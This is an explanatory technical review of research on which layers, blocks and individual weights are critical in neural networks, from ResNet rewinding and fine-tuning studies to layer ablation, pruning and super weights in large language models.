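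It is less clear that the smaller variance caused the improvement. Sun and colleagues also tested an older method that only shrinks some of the starting weights. That method did not stop the variance from growing during training, but it produced much of the same improvement in perplexity.

| Method | Perplexity, 130M weights | Perplexity, 250M weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 26.73 | 21.92 |
| Pre-LN with smaller starting weights | 26.04 | 20.98 |
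| Pre-LN with LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 |

The older method achieved about 70% of the improvement in the smaller model and 60% in the larger.

Simple arithmetic also gives no reason to expect the scaling to strengthen later layers. Suppose each unit's output is proportional to its input. After 100 scaled contributions, the squared length of the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, so its length is about 2.3 instead of 10. The next contribution has a length of only 0.1, which is about 4% of the sum's length, compared with 10% without the scaling. The scaling therefore initially makes later layers weaker relative to the sum, although training may reverse this.

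*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds something similar in trained models. LayerNorm Scaling did not improve the use of later layers on any of three diagnostics, and it concentrated computation in earlier ones. Models that gained layers during training did use their depth more. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model trained with LayerNorm Scaling, suggests that the method may help more at greater depth. But *LayerRoPE* (2026), which tested models of up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate separately for each method, found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256. The experiment comparing Pre-LN with Post-LN is therefore much stronger evidence for the explanation than LayerNorm Scaling's performance is.

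The growing sum cannot explain all critical modules. VGG networks have no such sum. The main ResNets in the rewinding experiments had no normalisation, so a larger x could produce a larger F(x). This explanation may apply to the ResNets that Veit and colleagues trained, because their blocks began with batch normalisation.

### Separating the classes

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of image classifiers, once they make no errors on the training images. In the last layer before the classification layer, the activations for images of the same class converge on their average. The averages for different classes also spread out until they are equally far apart, and as far apart as geometry allows.

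Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal: A neural collapse perspective*, measured how much each block contributes to this. For two classes with average activations μ₁ and μ₂, they calculated

(s₁² + s₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where s² is the average squared distance of a class's activations from their own average. They then added up the values for all pairs of classes. A low total means tight, well-separated clusters. If two averages are 10 apart and each s² is 4, the value is 0.04, and a block that reduces each s² to 1 without moving the averages lowers it to 0.01.

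They applied the measure to ResNets and to Swin Transformers, a type of vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations after each block to see how well it could predict the class.

The clusters became tighter with depth, in line with *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* and *Progressive Feedforward Collapse* (2024). Earlier research on small networks had found that each layer improved the separation by about the same factor, but Zhou and colleagues found that the last blocks contributed most. In deep ResNets on the CIFAR datasets, the early blocks also improved the separation, but the middle blocks added little. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 all showed this plateau and had almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.55%, 95.58% and 95.58%). ResNet-18 had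 no plateau and reached 94.72%. The extra depth mainly added middle blocks that did little to separate the classes.

This could explain why deep networks often tolerate the loss of middle blocks. But in fully connected and VGG networks, the last layers were among the most tolerant of rewinding, when they should have been the most critical if a module's contribution to separation determined how critical it is. They may be tolerant because a layer can improve the separation a great deal without changing many answers. In the ResNets on CIFAR, the final blocks tightened the clusters but raised probe accuracy relatively little, since the classes were already easy to tell apart. Conversely, a first layer that detects edges may separate the classes very little and still be essential to every later layer. Zhou and colleagues did not rewind or delete any blocks, so their study does not directly show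 which were critical.

On ImageNet, stronger separation in the later blocks was associated with larger gains in probe accuracy. If this explanation is right, rewinding those blocks should do more damage on ImageNet than on CIFAR. ResNet-18 is more sensitive to rewinding on ImageNet, which is consistent with this prediction, but a shortage of spare capacity could also explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues also trained networks on partly random labels and concluded that later layers are more prone to memorising them. Maini and colleagues found that the layers that matter for mislabelled examples are generally not the last ones. Both findings can be true, because Zhou and colleagues measured activations while Maini and colleagues altered layers. An earlier layer may hold the information needed to recognise a mislabelled image, while the wrong label appears in the activations only near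 the output.

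## Does the same module stay critical when the task changes?

In most of the experiments, which cover medical images, adversarial attacks, altered photographs, robot arms and mathematical problems, the modules that matter vary with the task, the network's training history and how performance is measured. Two of the proposed explanations, spare capacity and class separation, also suggest that critical modules can change with the task, because both depend on what the network has to learn. If a module's position in the network decided whether it was critical, the same modules would be critical for every task. In two language models, however, the layers most important for mathematics did stay the same through several kinds of further training.

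### Fine-tuning on chest X-rays

In transfer learning, a network trained on one task is trained further on another, a step called fine-tuning. In 2020, Neyshabur and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 50,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection to detect five conditions. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet.

Most layers of the fine-tuned network start with ImageNet weights, so rewinding one of them undoes only what that layer learned from the X-rays. The final layer starts from random weights, because its outputs have to match the new task.

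The rewinding results resembled those for ordinary image classifiers, except that the final layer became critical in the fine-tuned network, as Neyshabur and colleagues had expected. When a whole network trains from scratch, its earlier layers can adapt to a final layer that stays close to its random weights. Fine-tuning starts with earlier layers that already produce useful features, so the final layer probably has to adapt more.

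They also applied their revised version of module criticality, which measures from the best checkpoint instead of the final weights. This is useful when networks begin to overfit during training, as the X-ray networks did after a certain number of epochs.

By this measure, modules nearer the output were more critical. Neyshabur and colleagues describe the low-error region around each module's path as a valley. These valleys became narrower towards the output, so later modules tolerated less noise. In the MNIST and VGG networks, by contrast, the modules most sensitive to rewinding were near the input. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that early layers hold general features that many tasks can share, while later ones specialise in the new task.

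Their comparisons of activations partly support this. On the X-rays, the CKA similarity between the network before and after fine-tuning fell from 0.62 at the first convolution to 0.05 at the last stage. On clip-art drawings of everyday objects, it fell from 0.33 to 0.15 by the third stage, then rose to 0.50 at the last. ImageNet also contains many everyday objects, so the last stage may have needed less change for the drawings than for the X-rays.

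### Robustness to attacks

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by training it on attacked images, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. For example, a wide 34-layer ResNet classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training and 87% after adversarial training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried to recover some of that accuracy by retraining a layer that contributes little to robustness (*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, 2023).

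To find such a layer, they defined module robust criticality (MRC). The robust loss, R, is the loss on images that an attacker has changed in the most damaging way within a fixed limit. For layer i, with weights θᵢ,

MRC = the largest value of R(θ + Δθ) − R(θ)

among all changes Δθ that affect only layer i and satisfy ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε‖θᵢ‖. Zhu and colleagues set ε at 0.1, so the change can be up to a tenth of the size of the layer's weights. Unlike the original measure of criticality, MRC uses the worst change instead of random noise and does not need the starting weights.

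By definition, no retraining within this limit can raise the robust loss by more than the MRC. In practice, finding the worst weights and the worst images together takes too long. Zhu and colleagues therefore attack the images once, keep them fixed, and adjust the layer's weights to raise the loss. This search can miss the true maximum, so retraining could raise the robust loss by more than the calculated value.

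In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change found for one convolution in stage 2 raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered accuracy on attacked images by 2.9 percentage points. For a convolution in the last stage, the loss rose by 12.9 and accuracy fell by 53 points, nearly all of it. Chatterji and colleagues' example of a critical convolution in an ordinary ResNet-18 was also in stage 2. Depending on how the blocks were numbered, it may have been the same convolution that was least critical for robustness.

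The fine-tuning method has three steps:

1. Calculate the MRC of every layer and choose the layer with the lowest value.
2. Train that layer on ordinary images for ten epochs, keeping all the others fixed.
3. Mix the layer's old and new weights, (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new, and choose the mixture that most improves ordinary accuracy while lowering accuracy on attacked images by no more than 0.1 points.

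The best α was generally between 0.6 and 0.9. Across three networks and three datasets, accuracy on ordinary images rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points, averaging 1.7 (the paper's abstract gives around 1.5). Accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or foggy ones, also rose by 1.7 points on average, while accuracy on attacked images hardly changed. That last result is partly due to the third step, which allows almost no loss of robustness. Zhu and colleagues also used test accuracy to choose which fine-tuned weights to keep, so the gains would probably be slightly smaller on new images.

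The results for different choices of layer in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are more informative about criticality.

| Part retrained | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| A highly critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Five least critical layers | 83.70% | 52.35% |

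Ordinary accuracy improved by about two points whichever part Zhu and colleagues retrained, so choosing the right layer mainly preserved about one point of robustness. That comparison may be uneven, because the results showing a one-point loss can't have been produced under the rule in the third step. However, they also plotted the mixtures for several of these choices, and the network kept its robustness only when the least critical layer was retrained.

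Retraining the highly critical layer reduced robustness by only about one point, although the worst change to the same layer had reduced it by 53. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for the most harmful change, so a high MRC means that a large loss is possible but doesn't reliably predict one. Retraining the five least critical layers together also reduced robustness, probably because MRC, like the single-layer rewinding test, is measured with the rest of the network unchanged.

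### Surgical fine-tuning

A network often has to handle data that differ from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, studied how to adapt a trained network using a few labelled examples of the new data. They retrained one block at a time, compared the results with retraining the whole network, and found that the best block to retrain depended on what had changed in the data.

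| Change in the data | Best part to retrain | Accuracy, whole network | Accuracy, best part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | First block | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Different examples of the same broad categories | A middle block | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 labels in reverse order | Last layer | 85.9% | 93.8% |

In the last case, label 0 became 9, label 1 became 8, and so on. The earlier layers still separated the classes, and only the class names were wrong. Retraining the whole network on limited data risks disturbing useful weights along with the ones that need to change. The improvement was less clear on another dataset of new subcategories, where the difference was only 0.4 points, within the margin of error. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage of retraining only the first block also shrank as new data increased.

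Whether a task changes at the input or the output should affect which layer needs to change, as a two-layer network shows. Suppose the network's output is v · max(0, Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights and v the last layer's. If a reversible distortion A turns every input x into Ax, replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores every output. If all the correct outputs change sign instead, replacing v with −v produces the new outputs. Changing only B may not help, because if all the weights in v are positive, the output can't be negative whatever B is.

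Lee and colleagues also created shifts inside the network by adding noise to one part of a ResNet-26. When the noise was in the second block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.6%, while retraining only the first block gave 27.7%. Sometimes retraining a different part works about as well as retraining the noisy one. With noise in the last layer, retraining the third block gave 92.0% and retraining the last layer gave 91.8%.

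They describe module criticality as closely related to their analysis, but they did not measure it. The best module to retrain need not be the most critical one. When the order of the labels was reversed, the last layer needed new weights, but the first block was probably still essential to recognising the images. A criticality score from the original task may therefore help little in choosing what to retrain.

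Lee and colleagues instead tested a method that uses the new data to score each group of weights. The score is the size of the group's loss gradient divided by the size of its weights, and groups with higher scores learn faster. This method matched or beat retraining the whole network on all seven datasets in the comparison. With the labels in reverse order, though, it reached only 87.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% from retraining the last layer alone.

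### Robot arms trained in changing surroundings

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* compares agents that move two kinds of simulated robot arm to a target seen through a camera. Some agents trained in surroundings that always looked the same, while others trained with colours and textures that changed at every moment, which is meant to prepare them for the varied appearance of the real world.

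All the agents had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer and an output layer. The recurrent layer carries information from one moment to the next. In most agents, the later layers could be rewound to checkpoints from after the first few epochs with little harm to performance. Rewinding to early and intermediate checkpoints did more harm in agents trained in changing surroundings, so their layers kept learning useful things for longer.

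The researchers also disabled the memory by holding it at its average value. The success rate fell by 1 to 8 percentage points in agents trained in constant surroundings and by 16 to 33 points in those trained in changing surroundings. All the agents were tested in the same constant surroundings, so the difference must come from their training.

In nearly all agents, rewinding the recurrent layer's weights to their random starting values did little harm, so the trained values were not critical. These agents may still have depended on having a memory, because random recurrent weights can carry information forward.

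### Mathematical reasoning in language models

The earlier experiments on transfer and robustness mostly used image classifiers. With language models, researchers can keep the weights the same and change only the questions. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training and Invariant after Post-Training*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 8 billion and 7 billion weights. They set the attention and feed-forward weights of one transformer block, which they call a layer, to zero, then tested the model again.

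On two sets of mathematical problems, removing layer 23 from the Qwen model, or layer 15 or 18 from the Llama model, lowered accuracy far more than removing most other layers. The largest drops were 60% to 80%, compared with 10% to 30% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

Nepal and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of each model that had received further training. One was trained to follow instructions, one on the answers of a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and one by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers remained critical for mathematics in almost all cases, at every level of difficulty. The further training seems to have improved how the models used these layers without making them rely on different layers for mathematics.

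A simpler possible explanation for the contrast with factual questions is that mathematical answers may require more correct steps. If removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 90%, the chance of getting all ten steps of a mathematical answer right falls from about 90% to 35%, while a one-step factual answer loses only nine percentage points. In one example, the Qwen model without layer 23 set out a reading-speed problem correctly but calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Small errors like this could make a layer look critical for mathematics even if removing it does similar damage to each step of any task. But the number of steps doesn't explain why layer 23 matters so much more than its neighbours.

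Nepal and colleagues found that the models could no longer write coherent text after losing certain very early layers. A model in that state should struggle with any kind of question, so it is also too strong to conclude that factual recall has no critical layers.

Song, Wang and colleagues compared more kinds of task in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025). In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the first few layers cut accuracy by up to 80 points on a task that required finding a stored item, while removing later layers had almost no effect. On school mathematics problems, removing a middle layer could also greatly reduce accuracy. They conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on early layers, and reasoning more on later ones.

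However, they scored the retrieval task by the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, and the mathematics problems by the answers it wrote out. Even on the same general-knowledge questions, later layers appeared important only when the model had to write its answers. On multiple-choice mathematics questions scored by probabilities, removing a layer from the Llama model lowered accuracy by at most about six points, compared with 60 or more when it wrote out solutions to school problems. The two sets of mathematics problems also differ in other ways, but some of the apparent contrast between knowledge and reasoning probably comes from the scoring.

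Song and colleagues also reach a different conclusion about distillation, which they say spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests for Llama-3.1-8B, because its distilled version tolerated the loss of deeper layers slightly better but was still seriously damaged by losing early or middle ones. Distillation may therefore reduce the harm from removing some layers without changing which layers matter most.

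Newer work has looked for patterns across more models and tasks. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) skips one layer at a time during reasoning tasks and measures how much the later layers' activations change. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. Layers 15 and 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, fit this pattern better than layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model, Song and colleagues found some of the largest losses in mathematics after removing layers 6, 23 and 35 (the final layer), but they measured the effect on answers rather than activations.

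*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats knowledge and reasoning as two ends of a scale, since most tasks require both, and compares layer patterns across 16 models and 24 benchmarks. That range makes it easier to separate the effect of reasoning from the quirks of one test, which is difficult when a study compares two sets of mathematical problems with a single quiz.

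## Do a few layers or weights carry a large language model?

Researchers seldom rewind the layers of a large language model, because developers rarely publish the starting weights. They usually skip a layer instead, or set its output to zero, which has the same effect. In these experiments, a layer usually means a whole transformer block.

This changes what the test measures, since a network might work well with random weights in one layer and still fail without that layer.

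### Resetting the layers of speech recognisers

In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) trained Conformers, speech recognisers that add convolutions to a transformer, on about 960 hours of speech. Because they trained the networks themselves, they had the starting weights. They reset one layer at a time, either to its starting weights or to new random ones, and measured the word error rate.

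All three sizes of Conformer had some layers that tolerated resetting, and the larger ones had more of them. The larger networks also had more layers that gave a stable result over five training runs of each size. The networks had 10, 31 and 119 million weights but almost the same number of layers (16 or 17), so each layer held about 5% of the weights in every size. Dilution could explain some of the tolerance of very deep ResNets, but it can't explain the difference in tolerance between these Conformers, so that difference is good evidence for spare capacity.

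Replacing a layer's weights with new random ones did only slightly more harm than resetting them to their starting values, as in residual image classifiers. Conformers have residual connections around their modules, which probably helps. The critical layers tended to be nearer the output, whereas in the MNIST and VGG networks they were nearer the input. Batch normalisation made the layers less tolerant of these changes, so most of the experiments used group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each example.

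Zhou, Guliani and colleagues also used the pattern to save memory when phones or other small devices help to train a shared model. Each device can leave out some of the weights. Leaving out half of each of the four most tolerant layers removed 12% of the model's weights and gave a word error rate of 6.6%. Doing the same to the four most critical layers removed 10% and gave an error rate of 7.3%. But leaving out a fifth of every layer removed 11% and also gave 6.6%, so choosing the tolerant layers was only slightly better than treating all layers alike.

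### Skipping one layer at a time

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) skipped each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models had between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights. Without retraining, the altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy on a million tokens of text.

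The first layer was the main exception. Skipping it made the predictions extremely uncertain, with the probability spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into its initial list of numbers. Without it, the rest of the network receives input unlike any it received in training. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions mostly unchanged.

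The middle layers tolerated being skipped or swapped, and swapping two of them did less harm than skipping one. The network therefore depended more on their contributions than on their exact order. This fits the idea that a residual network contains many paths, although it doesn't show that the layers do the same job. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Its layers also have fewer weights, so skipping one removes less.

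In work on mathematical problems, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* reports that skipping middle layers causes the largest disturbance. The measure is

D(s, l) = ‖Δₗ − Δ̄ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

where Δₗ is what layer l normally adds to a token's list of numbers, and Δ̄ₗ is what it adds when the model skips an earlier layer s. If layer l normally adds a vector of length 10, and the new vector differs from it by a vector of length 4, the disturbance is 0.4.

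The middle layers had the largest effects even when the model skipped them only while processing the question and used them again while generating the answer. This suggests that they stored something while processing the question that later computation depended on.

The two results are compatible. Lad and colleagues looked at the next token in ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict and a large internal change may not alter the model's first choice. The disturbance measure counts every internal change, even those that don't affect the answer, so it can show that later layers use the output of the middle layers, but not how many answers depend on that output.

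A test on attention heads gives more direct evidence about answers. The researchers scored each head by whether it tended to combine information with other heads or to preserve information already present. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, removing the combining heads first reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random, and removing the preserving heads first reduced it least. The combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. The scores came from text that the models wrote for only ten mathematical questions, so they may not apply to other tasks.

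### Damage and recovery in one small model

The most uneven pattern comes from SmolLM2-135M, which has 135 million weights and 30 layers, numbered from 0. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* tested each layer by replacing its weights with the average of the weights in the layers before and after it, rather than by removing the layer. The effect ranged from a 0.6% fall in perplexity to a 63,419% rise, depending on the layer. Some of the damage may come from the substitute weights, since the average of two working layers is not necessarily a working layer.

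A separate test measured how fast 13 of the layers recovered from damage. It added random noise to one layer's weights, with a standard deviation half that of the weights, then trained only that layer for up to 200 steps. The intact model's perplexity was 22.6.

| Layer | Change in perplexity with averaged weights | Perplexity after noise | Perplexity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2,737% | 54.7 | 49.3 |
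| 8 | +2,396% | 58.4 | 35.6 |
| 10 | +9,871% | 58.7 | 42.2 |
| 11 | +63,419% | 4,323 | 175.9 |
| 17 | −0.6% | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| 24 | +115% | 26.8 | 19.6 |
| 29 | 0.0% | 1,289 | 41.5 |

Layer 11 stands out in both tests, and 200 steps of training did not repair it. Layers 8 and 10 recovered partly, while layer 24 recovered easily even though averaging its weights had more than doubled the perplexity. The paper suggests that layer 24's weights need to point in the right direction but don't need precise values. A simpler explanation is that the noise was milder than the averaging. The noise moved a layer's weights by about half their overall size, whereas averaging two unrelated neighbours would move them by about 1.2 times that size.

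The result for layer 29, the last layer, shows a problem with the original map. Replacing its weights apparently had no effect, yet adding noise to them raised the perplexity to 1,289. The averaging rule does not apply to the first and last layers because each has only one neighbour, so the recorded changes of exactly 0.0% probably mean that the test did not change them. The paper nevertheless labels both layers as redundant.

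This also affects an experiment that changed nine supposedly redundant layers together. Multiplying all their weights by 0.9 raised perplexity by only 19%, but setting them to zero raised it to about 15.5 million. The paper's table labels exactly nine layers as redundant, including the first and the last, and losing those two alone might account for much of the increase. The experiment therefore may not show that a model can lose layers singly but not jointly.

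Percentage increases in perplexity also exaggerate the contrast between layers, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Averaging the weights of layer 11 raised the loss by about 6.5, compared with about 0.2 for a layer where perplexity rose by 20%. The increase for layer 11 was roughly 35 times as large in loss, but more than 3,000 times as large as a percentage of perplexity.

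All these figures come from one very small model and ten English sentences. A fall of 0.6% on so little text is no evidence that layer 17 makes the model worse, although the paper calls it an "anti-layer". The perplexities after retraining are also hard to interpret. For six of the 13 layers, perplexity ended below the intact model's, so the extra training did more than repair the damage.

### Hybrid models

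Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Hybrid models therefore combine it with mechanisms that need less computation, such as linear attention or state space models, which keep a running summary of the text. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared two small models that do this in different ways.

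Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, of which 18 use linear attention and six use standard attention. Each of Falcon-H1-0.5B's 36 blocks runs a state space unit and an attention unit side by side, then adds their outputs. Borobia and colleagues removed one of these parts at a time and averaged the drop in accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

In Qwen, most of the damage came from removing a few layers. Removing layer 15, which uses standard attention, caused the largest drop in performance, followed by layer 0, which uses linear attention. In Falcon, the damage was spread more widely, although the first state space unit was still the most important part.

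The difference may be partly due to how the test works. Removing a Qwen layer also removes its feed-forward unit, while removing one part of a Falcon block leaves the other part and the feed-forward unit running. Falcon also has 1.5 times as many blocks as Qwen has layers. Each test therefore removes a smaller piece of Falcon, which would make its sensitivity look more evenly spread even if the two designs were equally uneven. Borobia and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between models for this reason.

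The importance of Qwen's first layer is clearer, because the comparison is within one model. Researchers removed six random layers in each of five trials. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 204,370 in the one trial that removed the first layer (layer 0), and to about 350 on average in the other four. The first layer changes a token's vector by about twice the vector's original length, compared with about half for other layers. It therefore supplies most of what the second layer receives, while most later layers adjust an existing signal.

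That single trial also distorts the study's comparison of random and deliberate removal. With the trial, which included layer 0, random removal raised perplexity to an average of 41,154, compared with 625 for removing the six standard attention layers. Without it, random removal did less harm than removing the attention layers. A random choice of six layers out of 24 includes layer 0 a quarter of the time, so an average over five trials depends heavily on how many of them happen to include it.

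The same caution applies to a comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer with 24 layers. Removing six random layers multiplied its perplexity by about 640,000, compared with about 5,400 for the hybrid, but each model's average depends on how often the random choices included its most critical layers. The hybrid may well be more tolerant, perhaps because its two mechanisms can partly replace each other.

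### Pruning and the choice of test

Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller or faster. If a model loses little when many layers are removed, the remaining ones might seem to carry it. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process* cites several studies that skipped, folded or merged layers with limited effect on many tasks, including *The unreasonable ineffectiveness of the deeper layers*. It adds that tests of multi-step mathematics are more sensitive to such changes. It is not surprising that models tolerate changes to deeper layers, since the growing sum in most transformers already weakens the effect of later blocks.

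The results for Falcon-H1 depend heavily on the choice of test. Borobia and colleagues removed all the units of one type from the early, middle or late third of the model, without retraining it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two multiple-choice tests and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution.

| Units removed | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
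|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 73.6% | 40% |
| State space, early third | 25.5% | 29.4% | 2% |
| State space, middle third | 45.4% | 59.2% | 28% |
| State space, late third | 53.8% | 67.6% | 16% |
| Attention, early third | 27.8% | 24.4% | 4% |
| Attention, middle third | 44.1% | 55.5% | 0% |
| Attention, late third | 55.3% | 65.9% | 26% |

Removing the 12 late state space units lowered the model's GSM8K score by 24 points, more than half of its original value, but lowered its MMLU score by only three points. MMLU alone would therefore make these units look almost dispensable. Each damaged version was tested on only 50 GSM8K problems and the intact model on 100, but a 24-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The 14-point drop after removing the late attention units is less certain.

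Written answers are probably more fragile because the model continues from its own mistakes. In a multiple-choice test, it only has to rank the correct option above the others. If damage makes every option 20 times less likely, the ranking and the score stay the same, even though the model is far worse at predicting text. This fits the contrast Song and colleagues found between ranked and written answers.

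Perplexity does not solve this problem, because it can miss the opposite kind of damage. Removing all the attention units from Falcon raised its perplexity only from 5.6 to 17.7, but lowered its MMLU score to 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can predict most words in ordinary text from the running summary, while a test question may depend on finding a particular earlier detail. A claim that a layer is dispensable therefore has to specify the task as well as the model.

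*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict a model's performance from the share of it that pruning removes, using curves whose coefficients differ between kinds of task. For pruning methods not used to fit the curves, testing the pruned model once can improve the prediction. For one such method, SlimGPT, this reduced the prediction error from 0.13 to 0.05. The same kind of curve also fitted a mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS-20B.

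Such a curve is useful only if the method of choosing what to remove is reasonably consistent. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing a quarter of the layers gave a perplexity of about 350 when the first layer was kept and above 200,000 when it was removed.

### How one weight can ruin a model

The unevenness extends to individual weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can destroy a model's ability to write text. The removal raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple's summary of the research for general readers, *The Super Weight*, calls the unusually large values that accompany super weights "super activations".

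Researchers had already noticed that a few values inside language models are far larger than the rest, appear at fixed positions and barely change with the input. Yu and colleagues traced these massive activations to super weights. The weights lie in down-projections, the matrices at the end of feed-forward units that shorten a long internal list of numbers back to the usual length.

An example with invented numbers shows how one of these weights could affect the whole network.

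1. The down-projection calculates each of its outputs as a weighted sum of the internal values. For one token, a particular internal value is 500. A weight of 2 on that value adds 1,000 to one output.
2. The residual connection adds this output to the token's list of 4,096 numbers and carries it forward. All the other numbers in the list have a size of about 1.
3. Each later unit normalises the list by dividing it by its typical size. Because of the one large entry, that size is √[(1,000² + 4,095)/4,096], or about 15.7. The ordinary entries shrink to about 0.06, and the large one becomes about 64.
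4. If we remove the weight, the typical size falls to 1. The later units now receive ordinary entries that are about 16 times larger than those they received in training, and the large entry is missing.

One weight therefore changes 4,096 inputs to every later unit, until some layer cancels the large value. Most other weights cannot do this because they multiply ordinary values and add little to the sum.

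Attention can spread the damage to other tokens. An attention unit scores the tokens it can draw on, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the large entry gives its token a score of 8 and 100 other tokens score 0, that token's share is about 97%. Without the large entry, its score might fall to 0 and its share to about 1%, so the unit would mix in roughly 30 times as much from the other tokens. If it had learned to ignore them in this situation, almost everything it added would be unwanted.

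Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, explain where the large values come from by approximating parts of a model with matrices. A token acquires a very large value when its input lies in the direction that such a matrix stretches most. The values can disappear suddenly, which they attribute to negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue means that a layer's output points against its input in some direction. For example, if a layer computes F(x) = −0.99x in the direction of the large value, the residual connection adds this to x and leaves only 1% of it.

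This explanation concerns the size and direction of signals. The rest of the network has adapted to a large, nearly constant value and fails when that value is missing, so the super weight need not hold any particular knowledge.

### Testing super weights in more models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They took five models with about 1 billion to 8 billion weights and set the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified to zero. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-1B it rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 61% to 27%, close to the score expected from guessing.

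In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose even more, from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In this test the model chooses among four given answers, and the damaged model could often still rank the correct one first. A researcher who used only this test would have missed most of the damage.

Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the effect depends on the input. They ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest activations in the down-projections. The same nine weights appeared every time, spread over layers 1 to 12 of the model's 16. This suggests that they are a stable feature of the trained network, although it does not show how much damage removing each one would cause.

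In five other models, they set the weights with the largest values to zero and found no measurable effect. They conclude that removing super weights does not damage every model. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a large weight has little effect if it multiplies a small value. The five models might have super weights that this method missed. The experiment does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, as was the distance a layer moved in the rewinding experiments.

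Training only the few weights that seem to matter most might be an efficient way to adapt a model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on the OLMo models with ARC-Easy.

| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% |
| 4,096 of the largest weights | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random weights in the down-projections | 64.2% |
| A low-rank change to the down-projections | 68.7% |

A low-rank change adjusts every weight in a matrix using a few simple patterns, so it needs few new numbers. Both this and training randomly chosen weights worked well. Training only the largest weights, even just 100 of them, reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The loss on the training examples still fell, so the model was fitting those examples while losing its general ability.

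These results are less clearly about super weights than the paper suggests. The researchers chose the weights by size, and in OLMo-1B only nine weights produced the largest activations for every passage, so the groups of 100 to 8,192 must have been almost entirely other large weights. Even so, the contrast with random weights is striking. As in surgical fine-tuning of image classifiers, a part's importance to the existing model does little to predict whether it is a good part to change.

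### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert is larger than a single weight but smaller than a whole layer. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small group of "super experts" that play a pivotal role in the model's computation. Losing one of them can do more harm than we might expect, given that each token goes to only a few experts. Super experts are common across open-weight models.

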